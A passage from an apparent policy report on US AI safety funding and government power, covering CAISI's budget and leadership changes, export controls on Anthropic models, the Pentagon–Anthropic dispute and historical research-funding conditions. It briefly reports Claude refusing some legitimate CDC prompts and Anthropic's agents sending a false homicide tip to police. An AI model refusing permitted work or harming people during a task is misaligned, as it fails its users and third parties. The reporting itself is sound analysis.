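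A bill in the House, H.R. 9363, would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Congress would still decide the agency's actual funding in separate spending laws. The $20 million is less than the administration requested. According to Transformer, a procedural rule limits such bills to a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million.

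The bill's sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million a year. He proposed that amount when the House Science Committee considered the bill in June, then withdrew the proposal. He also withdrew a proposal to lift a cap on how many technical experts CAISI can hire. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he said nobody could yet know exactly how much money CAISI needs.

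The House Science Committee expanded CAISI's duties but left the $20 million in the bill unchanged. According to the committee's record of the meeting, members added work on standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their answers, and assessments of AI systems that carry out AI research on their own. They then approved the bill 29 to 0.

Obernolte's $100 million is not far above the $84 million a year that IFP recommends as a minimum. But it doesn't measure the cost of CAISI's current work, because the same amount appears in his draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would also have CAISI license and oversee the private organisations that audit AI models.

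### Which ratio answers which question

The Energy Department's $434 million is about 29 times CAISI's $15 million. Leaving the loan out of CAISI's figure raises the ratio to 43, and using the $27 million request instead lowers it to 16. Each ratio compares roughly one year of funding for a programme with one year of funding for an office, so they give a fair idea of how much the government spends on AI for science relative to what it spends on its main testers of frontier AI.

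The $5 billion commitment to Genesis is over 300 times CAISI's annual funding, but that ratio compares several years of money from many agencies with one year at a single office. If the agencies spent the $5 billion evenly over five years, the annual ratio would be about 67. Some of the money would also have gone to research without Genesis. The larger ratio is therefore a poor measure of how a year's budget divides, though it gives some indication of which programme the White House wants people to notice.

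Neither comparison shows whether the government spends more on building frontier AI than on making it safe. Genesis mostly pays for specialised scientific models, while CAISI tests general-purpose ones. Calculating a national ratio would require every agency's AI spending sorted by purpose, and agencies don't publish it that way. The National Science Foundation requested $655 million for AI research in fiscal 2027 without separating work that makes models more capable from work that makes them safer. Congress gave NAIRR, the shared research computing programme, $30 million for fiscal 2026. That is three times CAISI's appropriation, but researchers can also use NAIRR for safety work.

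The cost of testing AI depends mainly on how many models there are and how many dangers need checking. The skilled work of building UK AISI's hardest cyber range, for example, probably cost far more than running a model through it. Four technology companies planned to invest $725 billion in 2026, about 48,000 times CAISI's budget, but that ratio exaggerates how hard it is for testers to keep up with industry.

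Comparing testers with testers avoids some of these problems. According to Transformer, UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The funding figure seems to include CAISI's loan, without which the ratio would be almost nine to one. Transformer also notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for recent models list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This is weak evidence that better-funded testers find more problems, because OpenAI and Anthropic both credited CAISI with finding weaknesses in 2025, and in June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments.

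### Military AI

The administration's fiscal 2027 request for the Pentagon included $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure and $53.6 billion to expand drone production, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The infrastructure request is about 1,700 times the administration's request for CAISI for the same year. Because both figures are requests for one fiscal year, this comparison is cleaner than most of those above and a good guide to the administration's priorities.

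It is a worse guide to actual spending. Both military sums were part of a $350 billion package that the administration hoped to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve some spending by a simple majority. The House Appropriations Committee called the plan "risky and uncoordinated". According to a report published alongside Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*, Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, thought Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation. The Senate committee's bill would move part of the package into the ordinary budget and includes $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them.

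People in the industry also use a much smaller number. The Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* quotes Kyle Stanford of PitchBook, a market research firm, telling investors that $13.5 billion of about $1 trillion in defence spending would go to autonomous systems and AI. He may have used a different year or a narrower definition. Drone spending makes up a large part of any broad total, and it pays for motors and batteries as well as software.

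Safety spending is hard to separate from the rest of a military budget. The Senate bill has $203 billion for "research, development, test, and evaluation", but much military testing is meant to establish whether equipment works. For an autonomous weapon, that is partly a safety question, since a system that can't tell a soldier from a farmer is both ineffective and dangerous. Government-owned data centres could also run tests of civilian models. One per cent of the $46 billion would be $460 million, more than four times what Obernolte wants for CAISI.

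### How large a share safety should get

Yoshua Bengio and co-authors proposed the best-known norm in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), which calls on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They argue that developers put far more resources into making systems more powerful than into controlling them, and estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety. Some of the missing work needs research breakthroughs, such as ways to understand a model's reasoning or supervise a system that knows more than its supervisor, and researchers would need to start before the most dangerous systems exist.

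A third of the $434 million in Genesis grants would be about $145 million, nearly ten times CAISI's funding. The Energy Department could pool that money and give it to specialists. This would make more sense than asking each team to spend a third of its own grant on limiting AI's harms, because a group modelling fusion plasma probably has nobody who studies deception in language models.

Choosing a third is a judgement about priorities. The reasons for it support spending much more than funders do now, but they would support a quarter or a half almost as well. Because the norm applies to research budgets, a government could meet it and still have no inspectors.

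Another approach is to ask what a particular sum would achieve. In *Expert Survey: AI Reliability & Security Research Priorities*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists to rate 105 research areas on how much solving each problem would reduce the risk of severe harm, and whether an extra $10 million or so would bring significant progress. Unlike a fixed share, these ratings can help a funder choose projects. At $10 million each, ten areas would cost $100 million and all 105 would cost just over $1 billion.

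The specialists surveyed may be too hopeful about what money would do for the problems they work on, and 53 people can't know 105 areas equally well. Still, their answers give a reason for a budget of a certain size, which the ratio between two budgets does not.

### Whether the ratio matters

Rules cost the government little to write, and companies pay for much of the compliance. The $25 million that Scott Alexander guesses safety testing would cost, for example, is a private expense and wouldn't appear in a public budget. A government could also charge developers for the testing it does itself. Five frontier developers paying $20 million each would cover Obernolte's $100 million. How a country divides its budget therefore may not reflect how strict its limits are, or whether it has any.

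The ratio can also improve without making anyone safer. If Congress halved the Genesis grants, they would fall from 29 times CAISI's funding to about 14 times, but CAISI could not test any more models than it can now.

Money also doesn't give a testing office influence, and CAISI would be just as easy to overrule with $100 million. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, but that its findings had little effect on the decision. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days.

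Yet a rule that costs little to write can be expensive to enforce. Suppose a law bans the release of any model that can take over a company's network, help make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. Five developers each release four models a year, and testing one model for one of these dangers takes five people a month. Testing every model for all three dangers would take 300 person-months a year, or 25 full-time testers, not counting the staff needed to design new tests or visit data centres. The 34 posts in the administration's request would cover the testing but leave only nine people for that other work.

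In an April 2026 letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations urged Congress to fund NIST and CAISI, calling technical standards and test methods "prerequisites for an effective federal AI governance framework". The signatories included groups worried about catastrophe, the business software company Workday and a software trade association. The letter appealed to American competitiveness at least as much as to safety, which may be why such different groups signed it.

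Enforcement depends on whether the safety budget covers the work, so a large ratio of development to safety spending is at most a reason to look more closely. CAISI's budget has stayed at $10 million for three years, which is more worrying than the 29 to 1 ratio because models have become much more capable in that time and Congress is preparing to give CAISI more tasks. The ratio matters more for research, because safety research has to keep pace with work on stronger models, while chatbot testing doesn't have to keep pace with fusion grants.

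### People as well as money

A larger budget may not produce more safety work quickly. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that CAISI could use more resources, but that people who can test frontier models can easily earn more in the private sector. He wants them to join the government for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop. Some will accept lower pay for a while, as many of UK AISI's staff have.

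The fiscal 2027 request comes to about $470,000 for each new post. That is nearly three times the top salary in the government's 2025 AI evaluation budget, so most of the increase would presumably go to computing, contractors and other costs. CAISI could use the money to offer better salaries if pay rules allowed it, but the cap on technical experts would still limit how many it could hire.

If governments and companies compete for the same few hundred testers, some of any extra money will only raise their pay, as Goolsbee found for scientists in general. When CAISI hires a tester from Anthropic's safety team, the country has no more testers than before, though it may still benefit because the tester no longer works for the company whose models need testing.

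Training new people takes years, and a plan to support it conflicts with proposed federal budget cuts. In June the House Science Committee voted 35 to 0 for a bill that would have the National Science Foundation support fellowships and training for people who build, evaluate and govern AI systems. But the foundation expects that the administration's proposed cuts would reduce the share of research and fellowship proposals it can fund from 18% to 7%.

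## Whether governments use their power to limit harm

Testers can find a dangerous ability in a model, but somebody with more authority has to act on the finding. The arguments for state capacity and for pairing both depend on that happening. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to restrict its most powerful models. Less than four months earlier, it had blacklisted the company for refusing to lift two limits on how the military could use its AI.

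### CAISI's year

CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it at the start of President Trump's second term. No statute sets out its duties. Developers let it test their models under voluntary agreements, and as Transformer points out, neither they nor other federal agencies have to follow its advice.

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became head of the US government's AI-testing unit in April 2026 and left four days later at the White House's request. Some officials attributed his departure to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times.

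His successor, Chris Fall, announced in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give CAISI early access to their models. Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI model access* reports that the companies would reduce or disable the models' safeguards for these tests. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with CAISI since the Biden years, so it now had agreements with most of the leading American developers.

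White House officials soon told CAISI to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order, which President Trump signed on 2 June. Harris and Cho explain in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the order called for a voluntary framework for the government and companies to evaluate frontier models together. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, then told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the administration put the order into effect. Others in the administration complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

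Fall resigned in July after three months, and *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) found no public explanation. By October the office had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. That month the administration reportedly planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the science adviser. A White House official attributed the planned move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

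In November, two former officials told the Associated Press about a looser arrangement in which CAISSI's officials would report informally to a White House office. The AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* adds that the office had no permanent head and still wasn't publishing its research. The halt that officials had tied to the June order had lasted five months.

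Some of this can reasonably be defended. A detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help criminals, and security agencies may know about threats that CAISSI doesn't. Some people told the Associated Press that working closer to the president could make the office more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. UK AISI is close to its own head of government, since its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

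But UK AISI publishes many of its results, so outsiders can compare them with ministers' decisions. Critics of the American arrangement fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Neither news report gives an example of this, but the public would be unlikely to notice it now that publication has halted.

OpenAI has asked the government to give the office more resources and responsibilities. The company may value the office's expertise. It may also prefer to deal with a technical office that can't block a release, rather than with security officials who might try to.

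### Export controls on Mythos and Fable

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and a related model, Mythos 5, to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny all foreign nationals access to both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Anthropic switched the models off for all its customers. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access.

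CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, seems to have tested one of the models days before the order. Fall reportedly received a briefing on its technical capabilities. According to Transformer, however, the decision resulted from a struggle for influence among people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles, David Sacks (Trump's former AI adviser) and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the department to work with Anthropic to reopen access. CAISI also had only a marginal role when the White House delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

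These decisions are evidence that governments sometimes restrain AI companies. The administration took two of the world's most advanced models off the market within three days of their release, ten days after announcing that evaluation would be voluntary.

It's harder to tell whether the controls prevented any harm. As written, they would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5, and they affected everyone only because of how Anthropic complied. CAISI's assessments weren't public, so outsiders had no official test results to explain why the models were considered too dangerous on 12 June but acceptable on 30 June. Anthropic might have fixed a serious flaw in between, or Bessent and Wiles might have won the argument.

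Elected leaders and their appointees should probably make such decisions, since the decisions involve diplomacy and economics as well as test results. A rule requiring these leaders to respond to the evaluator's findings would still leave the choice to them.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes this policy as purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't enforce it through the software or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

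In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's generative AI portal. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses", and the company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every Pentagon contract to buy AI services.

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, the company argued that existing law wasn't written to address what AI makes possible. For example, an agency might lawfully hold millions of scattered records, too many for its staff to read, and a model could combine them into a file on every person mentioned.

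Hegseth called these concerns understandable but said that no supplier would have a veto over the Pentagon. This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company, and a commander needs to know that a tool will work during an operation. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

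When a contract allows "all lawful uses" instead of setting its own limits, the only limits are those in law. For autonomous weapons, the main American rule has been a Pentagon directive, last revised in 2023, that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban such weapons, and the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it didn't, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Those threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do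 any business with the company.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled mostly in Anthropic's favour. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't inspect. Lin added that the Pentagon could still choose its suppliers.

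In September, judges on the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the contract allowed. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but considered them irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The statute covers anyone who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority read that phrase to include arranging or controlling how the product works. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes Anthropic's objection that this reading could apply to every government contractor.

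Anthropic's objection seems strong, because every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The majority's fear also has some basis, because safeguards can obstruct legitimate government work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though nothing in the court record suggests malice, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

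The two rulings are compatible. The Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but other agencies may use it, and contractors may use it in their other business. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to reconsider. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, when the court still hadn't decided, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably rehear the case.

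In this dispute, the government's leverage came mainly from the supply-chain label. Losing the Pentagon agreement would hardly have hurt Anthropic, since it was worth at most $200 million over two years. That is about 0.2% of the company's annual revenue, based on the $47 billion rate it reported in May. The label was far more powerful because it also affected contractors, and Anthropic says it has cost the company billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

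The Pentagon had alternatives, since by May it had agreements with xAI, Google and six other technology companies to use their AI on classified systems. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out using its AI for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. This suggests the Pentagon may object less to such limits than to letting a supplier interpret them.

Congress could settle the underlying question by writing the limits into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved new rules on AI and autonomous weapons in its annual defence bill. The bill includes a provision from Senator Mark Kelly to keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). A spectator's account of Anthropic's July hearing, *dispatch from anthropic v department of war summary judgment*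 (2026), mentions another proposal, which would bar the Pentagon from labelling an American company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms.

None of this was law by the start of December. In July, the Senate voted 50–46 to begin debating the defence bill, short of the 60 votes required, according to Mondaq's *Senate NDAA Provision Seeks To Restrict Defense Industry Stock Buybacks, Shareholder Dividends*. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. They plan to investigate federal agencies' use of AI surveillance tools next year, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

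### Rules for the government's own AI

Civilian agencies do have rules on how they use AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued them in March 2024 in memorandum M-24-10. The memorandum covered systems that affect people's rights or safety, such as those that help decide who gets a benefit or that control a dam. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to assess the likely harms, test each system in realistic conditions and set up monitoring. They had to stop using any system that didn't meet these requirements, unless they had an extension or a waiver. For systems that affected rights, they also had to look for discrimination, tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them, and let people opt out where feasible.

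Under Trump, OMB replaced this in April 2025 with M-25-21, which put both kinds of system into a single "high-impact" category and gave agencies another year to comply. Agencies must still test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, keep them under human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. They must still stop using any that don't comply. The memorandum dropped the specific duties on discrimination, notice and opting out, and it puts much more emphasis on removing obstacles to adoption.

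More of Biden's policy survived in the rules for federal agencies than in those for private developers. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked the requirement that developers report large training runs. The agency rules may have fared better partly because a faulty system that cut off veterans' benefits would embarrass officials of either party. But both memoranda exempt national security systems, so neither covers the uses that Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive the safeguards for a particular system.

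Trump added a different kind of rule in July 2025, when he barred agencies from buying AI that slants its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Engadget calls this an ideological test for suppliers. The rule shows that a government can readily attach conditions to its purchases, and that those conditions need not concern safety.

### Police purchases and innovation in China

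In China, local governments have paid for AI partly to control their citizens. In *AI-tocracy*, a study of facial recognition, Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) measured how this affected unrest and innovation.

The economists took 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports around the world. They matched these by place and date to almost three million Chinese government contracts, which show when local police bought facial recognition systems and cameras. Purchases rose in the quarter after an episode of unrest.

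The economists then asked whether the technology reduced later protests. Because police buy most where they expect trouble, the economists needed a cause of unrest that local police couldn't control, and they used weather that makes people more likely to gather in the streets. Such weather increased unrest in places that had bought little facial recognition, but had a weaker effect in places that had bought a lot. This suggests that the systems deterred protest, though the economists acknowledge that they couldn't measure the effect directly.

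Companies that won the contracts produced about 49% more software over the next two years, including products for commercial customers, and became more likely to export. Competitors without contracts didn't noticeably suffer. The economists suggest that the two effects could sustain each other, with AI helping the regime stay in power and the regime's spending helping the AI companies innovate.

The study relies on news reports, which miss many protests in a country that censors them. Its finding on innovation, like the earlier one on police data, applies poorly to frontier language models. But the study does show that the same purchases funded AI capabilities and enabled state misuse. A law against private misuse of facial recognition would not have prevented that misuse, because the customer was the police.

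Courts, elections and a free press constrain American police and soldiers. Those constraints have helped Anthropic, which won one of its two cases and has kept its civilian customers. They work more slowly against secret surveillance, because people who don't know the government is watching them can't challenge it in court.

### Voluntary promises and the power to punish

Defenders of the US government can argue that it has moved a long way towards limits since Trump scrapped Biden's AI order. By autumn 2026, his administration had testing arrangements with the main developers, a framework for evaluating frontier models and a safety accord with six companies. Voluntary testing also lets companies start before Congress agrees on legislation, and officials can learn which tests are useful before making them compulsory.

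The accord, which Trump signed with the companies in late September, is the weakest part of this argument. It is 308 words long and says developers should follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute told the Associated Press, in a story carried by the Los Angeles Times, that Biden's voluntary agreements at least had specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, said the accord was no substitute for "hard law". The administration hasn't explained how it will check whether companies keep their promises.

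An incident soon afterwards showed how much the accord relies on companies to report their own incidents. In October Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. The White House responded that notifying the authorities and repairing the damage were "not optional". Yet Anthropic had come forward voluntarily, and the accord has no penalty for a company that stays silent.

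The policy has also been less consistent than its overall direction suggests. In May the White House was reportedly considering a working group that could review new models before their release, but the order Trump signed a month later made evaluation voluntary. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has since opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. The investigation may matter more than the accord because the FTC has legal powers. But the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also serves on the Super Intelligence Force, whose job is to keep the United States dominant in AI.

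Giving the government stronger powers would also raise the problem of how to limit them. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londoño (2026) argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits. He says this threatens protected speech and makes guardrails on government as urgent as guardrails on the companies.

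If the president could block any model he considered unsafe, he could also block the models of a company that had criticised him, and the courts might take months to overturn the decision. The Pentagon dispute is an example of this danger. Anthropic could afford the lawsuits, but a start-up in the same position might have accepted the Pentagon's terms.

This is a reason to define safety powers carefully. A law could allow the government to stop a release only when a model fails a published test, require it to give the company its reasons, and let a judge review the decision within days. Such a law would restrain officials as well as developers. It would need strong wording, because the appeals court in Washington excused the Pentagon's procedural lapses on the ground that the Pentagon would have made the same decision if it had followed the rules.

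### Statute, independence and publication

The officials who prevailed in 2026 had statutory authority. The Commerce Department used its export powers and the Pentagon used procurement law, while the government's AI testers had only agreements and their own expertise. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill, would establish the testing office in law and order a study of whether the office needs more authority or should move out of NIST. Legal status would make it harder for an administration to abolish the office or quietly take over its work.

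Statutes also last longer than executive policy. OMB replaced its rules on agencies' AI after about a year, without asking Congress. But a statute that is too broad can increase the danger, and the law behind the surviving supply-chain designation may be too broad.

Independence would have mattered most in April, when the White House removed Burns. A fixed term, with dismissal only for a stated cause, might have kept him in office, though American courts have become less willing to let Congress protect officials from the president in this way. Evaluators also need independence from the companies they test. OpenAI and Anthropic have promoted outside evaluation firms but can limit those firms' access or stop using them.

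Publishing test results is probably the easiest of these protections to introduce, and UK AISI shows it can work without a statute or a power to block releases. The Associated Press compares AI testing with American car safety, where the government crashes new cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards. Congress could require a public summary of each frontier model's test within, say, 30 days of the model's release, leaving out any details that would help an attacker. Officials who overrode the testers would have to explain why.

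A handful of episodes under one administration can't show how much each protection would achieve alone. UK AISI has influence without legal powers partly because ministers currently want its advice, and a different prime minister might not. Publication works as a protection only if people outside the executive can use the information. In China, a public report that facial recognition was suppressing protests might have encouraged more police forces to buy it.

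## Whether conditions attached to public money have worked

In other fields, governments have tried most of the proposed ways of attaching limits to AI funding. American funders have set safety rules for genetic engineering, stopped paying for dangerous virus experiments, reserved part of a research budget for ethics, and threatened to reclaim subsidies from chipmakers that expand in China. Earlier, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

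### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and called the result recombinant DNA. Some worried that an experiment might accidentally make a harmless bacterium infectious. In 1974 leading researchers called for a halt to certain experiments until an international meeting could discuss the danger. The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, California.

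The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, then turned the Asilomar recommendations into stricter and more detailed guidelines. These prohibited some experiments and required the rest to use physical barriers, such as secure laboratories, and biological ones, such as bacteria that survive poorly outside the lab. On 23 June 1976, NIH announced that the guidelines applied immediately to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors, and that it expected other laboratories to adopt them too (NIH 1976). Its director also planned to ask journal editors to have authors describe their containment measures, which would give privately funded scientists who wanted to publish a reason to follow the guidelines.

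NIH had no power over laboratories it didn't fund, but its rules on recombinant DNA research spread beyond its own grantees. Johnson (1982) reports in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a history written for Congress, that other federal agencies imposed the rules on their grantees and most companies chose to comply. The companies may have feared stricter rules from Congress. Four congressional committees held hearings in 1977, and the bills before them ranged from licensing laboratories to banning the research until someone had assessed the risk. None of those bills reached the floor of either chamber. A milder bill in 1980, which would only have made unfunded laboratories notify the government, also failed. Several states and local governments passed their own rules.

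Under NIH (2024), an institution that takes any NIH money for recombinant DNA research must now follow the guidelines in all its research of that kind, "irrespective of the source of funding". So a university can't avoid the rules by using a donor's money for its riskiest experiments. If an institution breaks the rules, NIH can suspend or end its funding for recombinant DNA research there, or require advance approval for every such project.

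NIH used these powers in December 1977, when it withheld funds for recombinant DNA research from a Harvard professor who hadn't filed the required safety agreement, according to The Harvard Crimson's *NIH Withholds DNA Research Funds* (1977). Officials noticed the agreement was missing only after the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, asked them to investigate.

In July 1980 a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) used recombinant genes in experiments on patients in Israel and Italy. He didn't have permission from UCLA or the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and he hadn't told the Israeli authorities that the genes were recombinant. He paid for the experiments with non-federal money, apart from some NIH support in the initial phases. NIH withheld $162,283 from a separate grant for research on gene transfer in mice, and required advance approval for his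 later work on human subjects or recombinant DNA. He complained that a UCLA committee had held an earlier proposal for a year without deciding on it. The Departmental Appeals Board accepted that the delay might explain his conduct but not that it excused it, and upheld the penalty in *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982). NIH withheld the money eighteen months after the experiments, too late to protect those patients, though the penalty may have deterred other researchers.

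As scientists gained experience, many concluded that the early fears were exaggerated, and NIH relaxed the rules. In 1980 it reduced precautions for many experiments with a weakened strain of *E. coli*, which about 80% of studies used, and in 1981 it exempted work with that strain. In 1982 its advisers voted 17 to 3 to keep the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. They decided against adding a ban on using recombinant DNA for biological weapons because a 1972 treaty already prohibited it. The guidelines have lasted fifty years, though NIH published a draft replacement in August 2026, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*.

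The case closely resembles AI in some ways, since researchers raised the alarm themselves and the worst dangers were hypothetical. But frontier AI companies don't depend on federal grants the way university biologists did. Biotech companies' voluntary compliance is encouraging, though it may have lasted because the rules became easier to follow every few years. A frontier AI developer that followed a comparable rule might have to hold back a model while its competitors released theirs.

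### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily, to help scientists understand it or prepare for an outbreak. In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the U.S. government paused new funding for some of this work. The pause covered experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals (U.S. Government, 2014). Tests on naturally occurring viruses could usually continue, and an agency head could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security.

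A funding pause needs no separate penalty because the government doesn't release the money, but it stops only the people who were going to receive that money. The government only asked scientists who already had federal grants, and those who had none, to pause voluntarily. Officials expected to have a permanent policy in less than a year, but NIH didn't lift the pause until December 2017, when the government replaced it with case-by-case reviews.

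In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for high-risk life science research and gave officials 120 days to write a stricter policy. They missed that deadline by almost eleven months. Cobb (2026) notes in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the projects NIH flagged in June 2025 will remain suspended until agencies issue their own guidance and set up reviews. Some scientists have therefore had to stop work for more than a year while officials decided whether their research was dangerous.

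The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven results and could seriously harm society. The results include helping a pathogen resist treatment and reviving an extinct one. Research that could lead to one of them needs a favourable review by a new independent body. If a project unexpectedly falls under the ban, the lead scientist must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Scientists and institutions that fail to recognise and report such work can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which scientists state that their research isn't dangerous.

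These are strong terms for anyone who needs a federal grant, but the government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research in the United States would require a new law. The Washington Examiner's *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments* points out that Trump's 2025 order had also demanded a strategy within 180 days for research without federal funding. The 2026 policy leaves that problem to a working group.

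For now, the government "strongly" encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar safeguards, and warns that refusing may count against them if they later apply for grants or contracts. A company that never intends to apply can ignore the warning. Institutions that do receive federal life sciences money must report dangerous experiments they fund from other sources, but the policy doesn't forbid them. It is weaker in this respect than the recombinant DNA guidelines, which bind the whole institution.

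The policy also cannot control research paid for with foreign money. It bans American funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern" and requires American safety standards for research the United States funds elsewhere, but a foreign laboratory funded by its own government can continue its work. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that some infectious disease experts fear the ban will leave the United States less prepared for outbreaks. If they are right and others continue the research, the country will lose some of the benefits and still face much of the danger.

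The policy hardly limits AI. It generally permits purely computational research, even the use of software to design a new form of a pathogen. The ban would apply if a scientist made that pathogen with federal money. A White House office will set up a group to monitor AI in biology, but Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials didn't ban the use of AI in hazardous projects. If design becomes the most dangerous step, a limit that starts with laboratory work will apply too late.

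### The genome project's ethics budget

A funder can also impose a condition on itself. In 1988 James Watson, who led the American part of the Human Genome Project, was asked about the project's risks at a press conference and announced on the spot that 3% to 5% of its budget would pay for research on the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of genetics. Congress later required the share by law. ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024) reports that at least 5% of the genome institute's budget for outside research must go to the programme, which came to $23.53 million in fiscal 2023.

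The requirement protected the programme's funding well. The programme has outlasted the Human Genome Project by more than two decades, and Dolan, Lee and Cho describe how its work grew into a field of study. But the requirement binds only the institute, so geneticists, insurers and employers can ignore the research without penalty.

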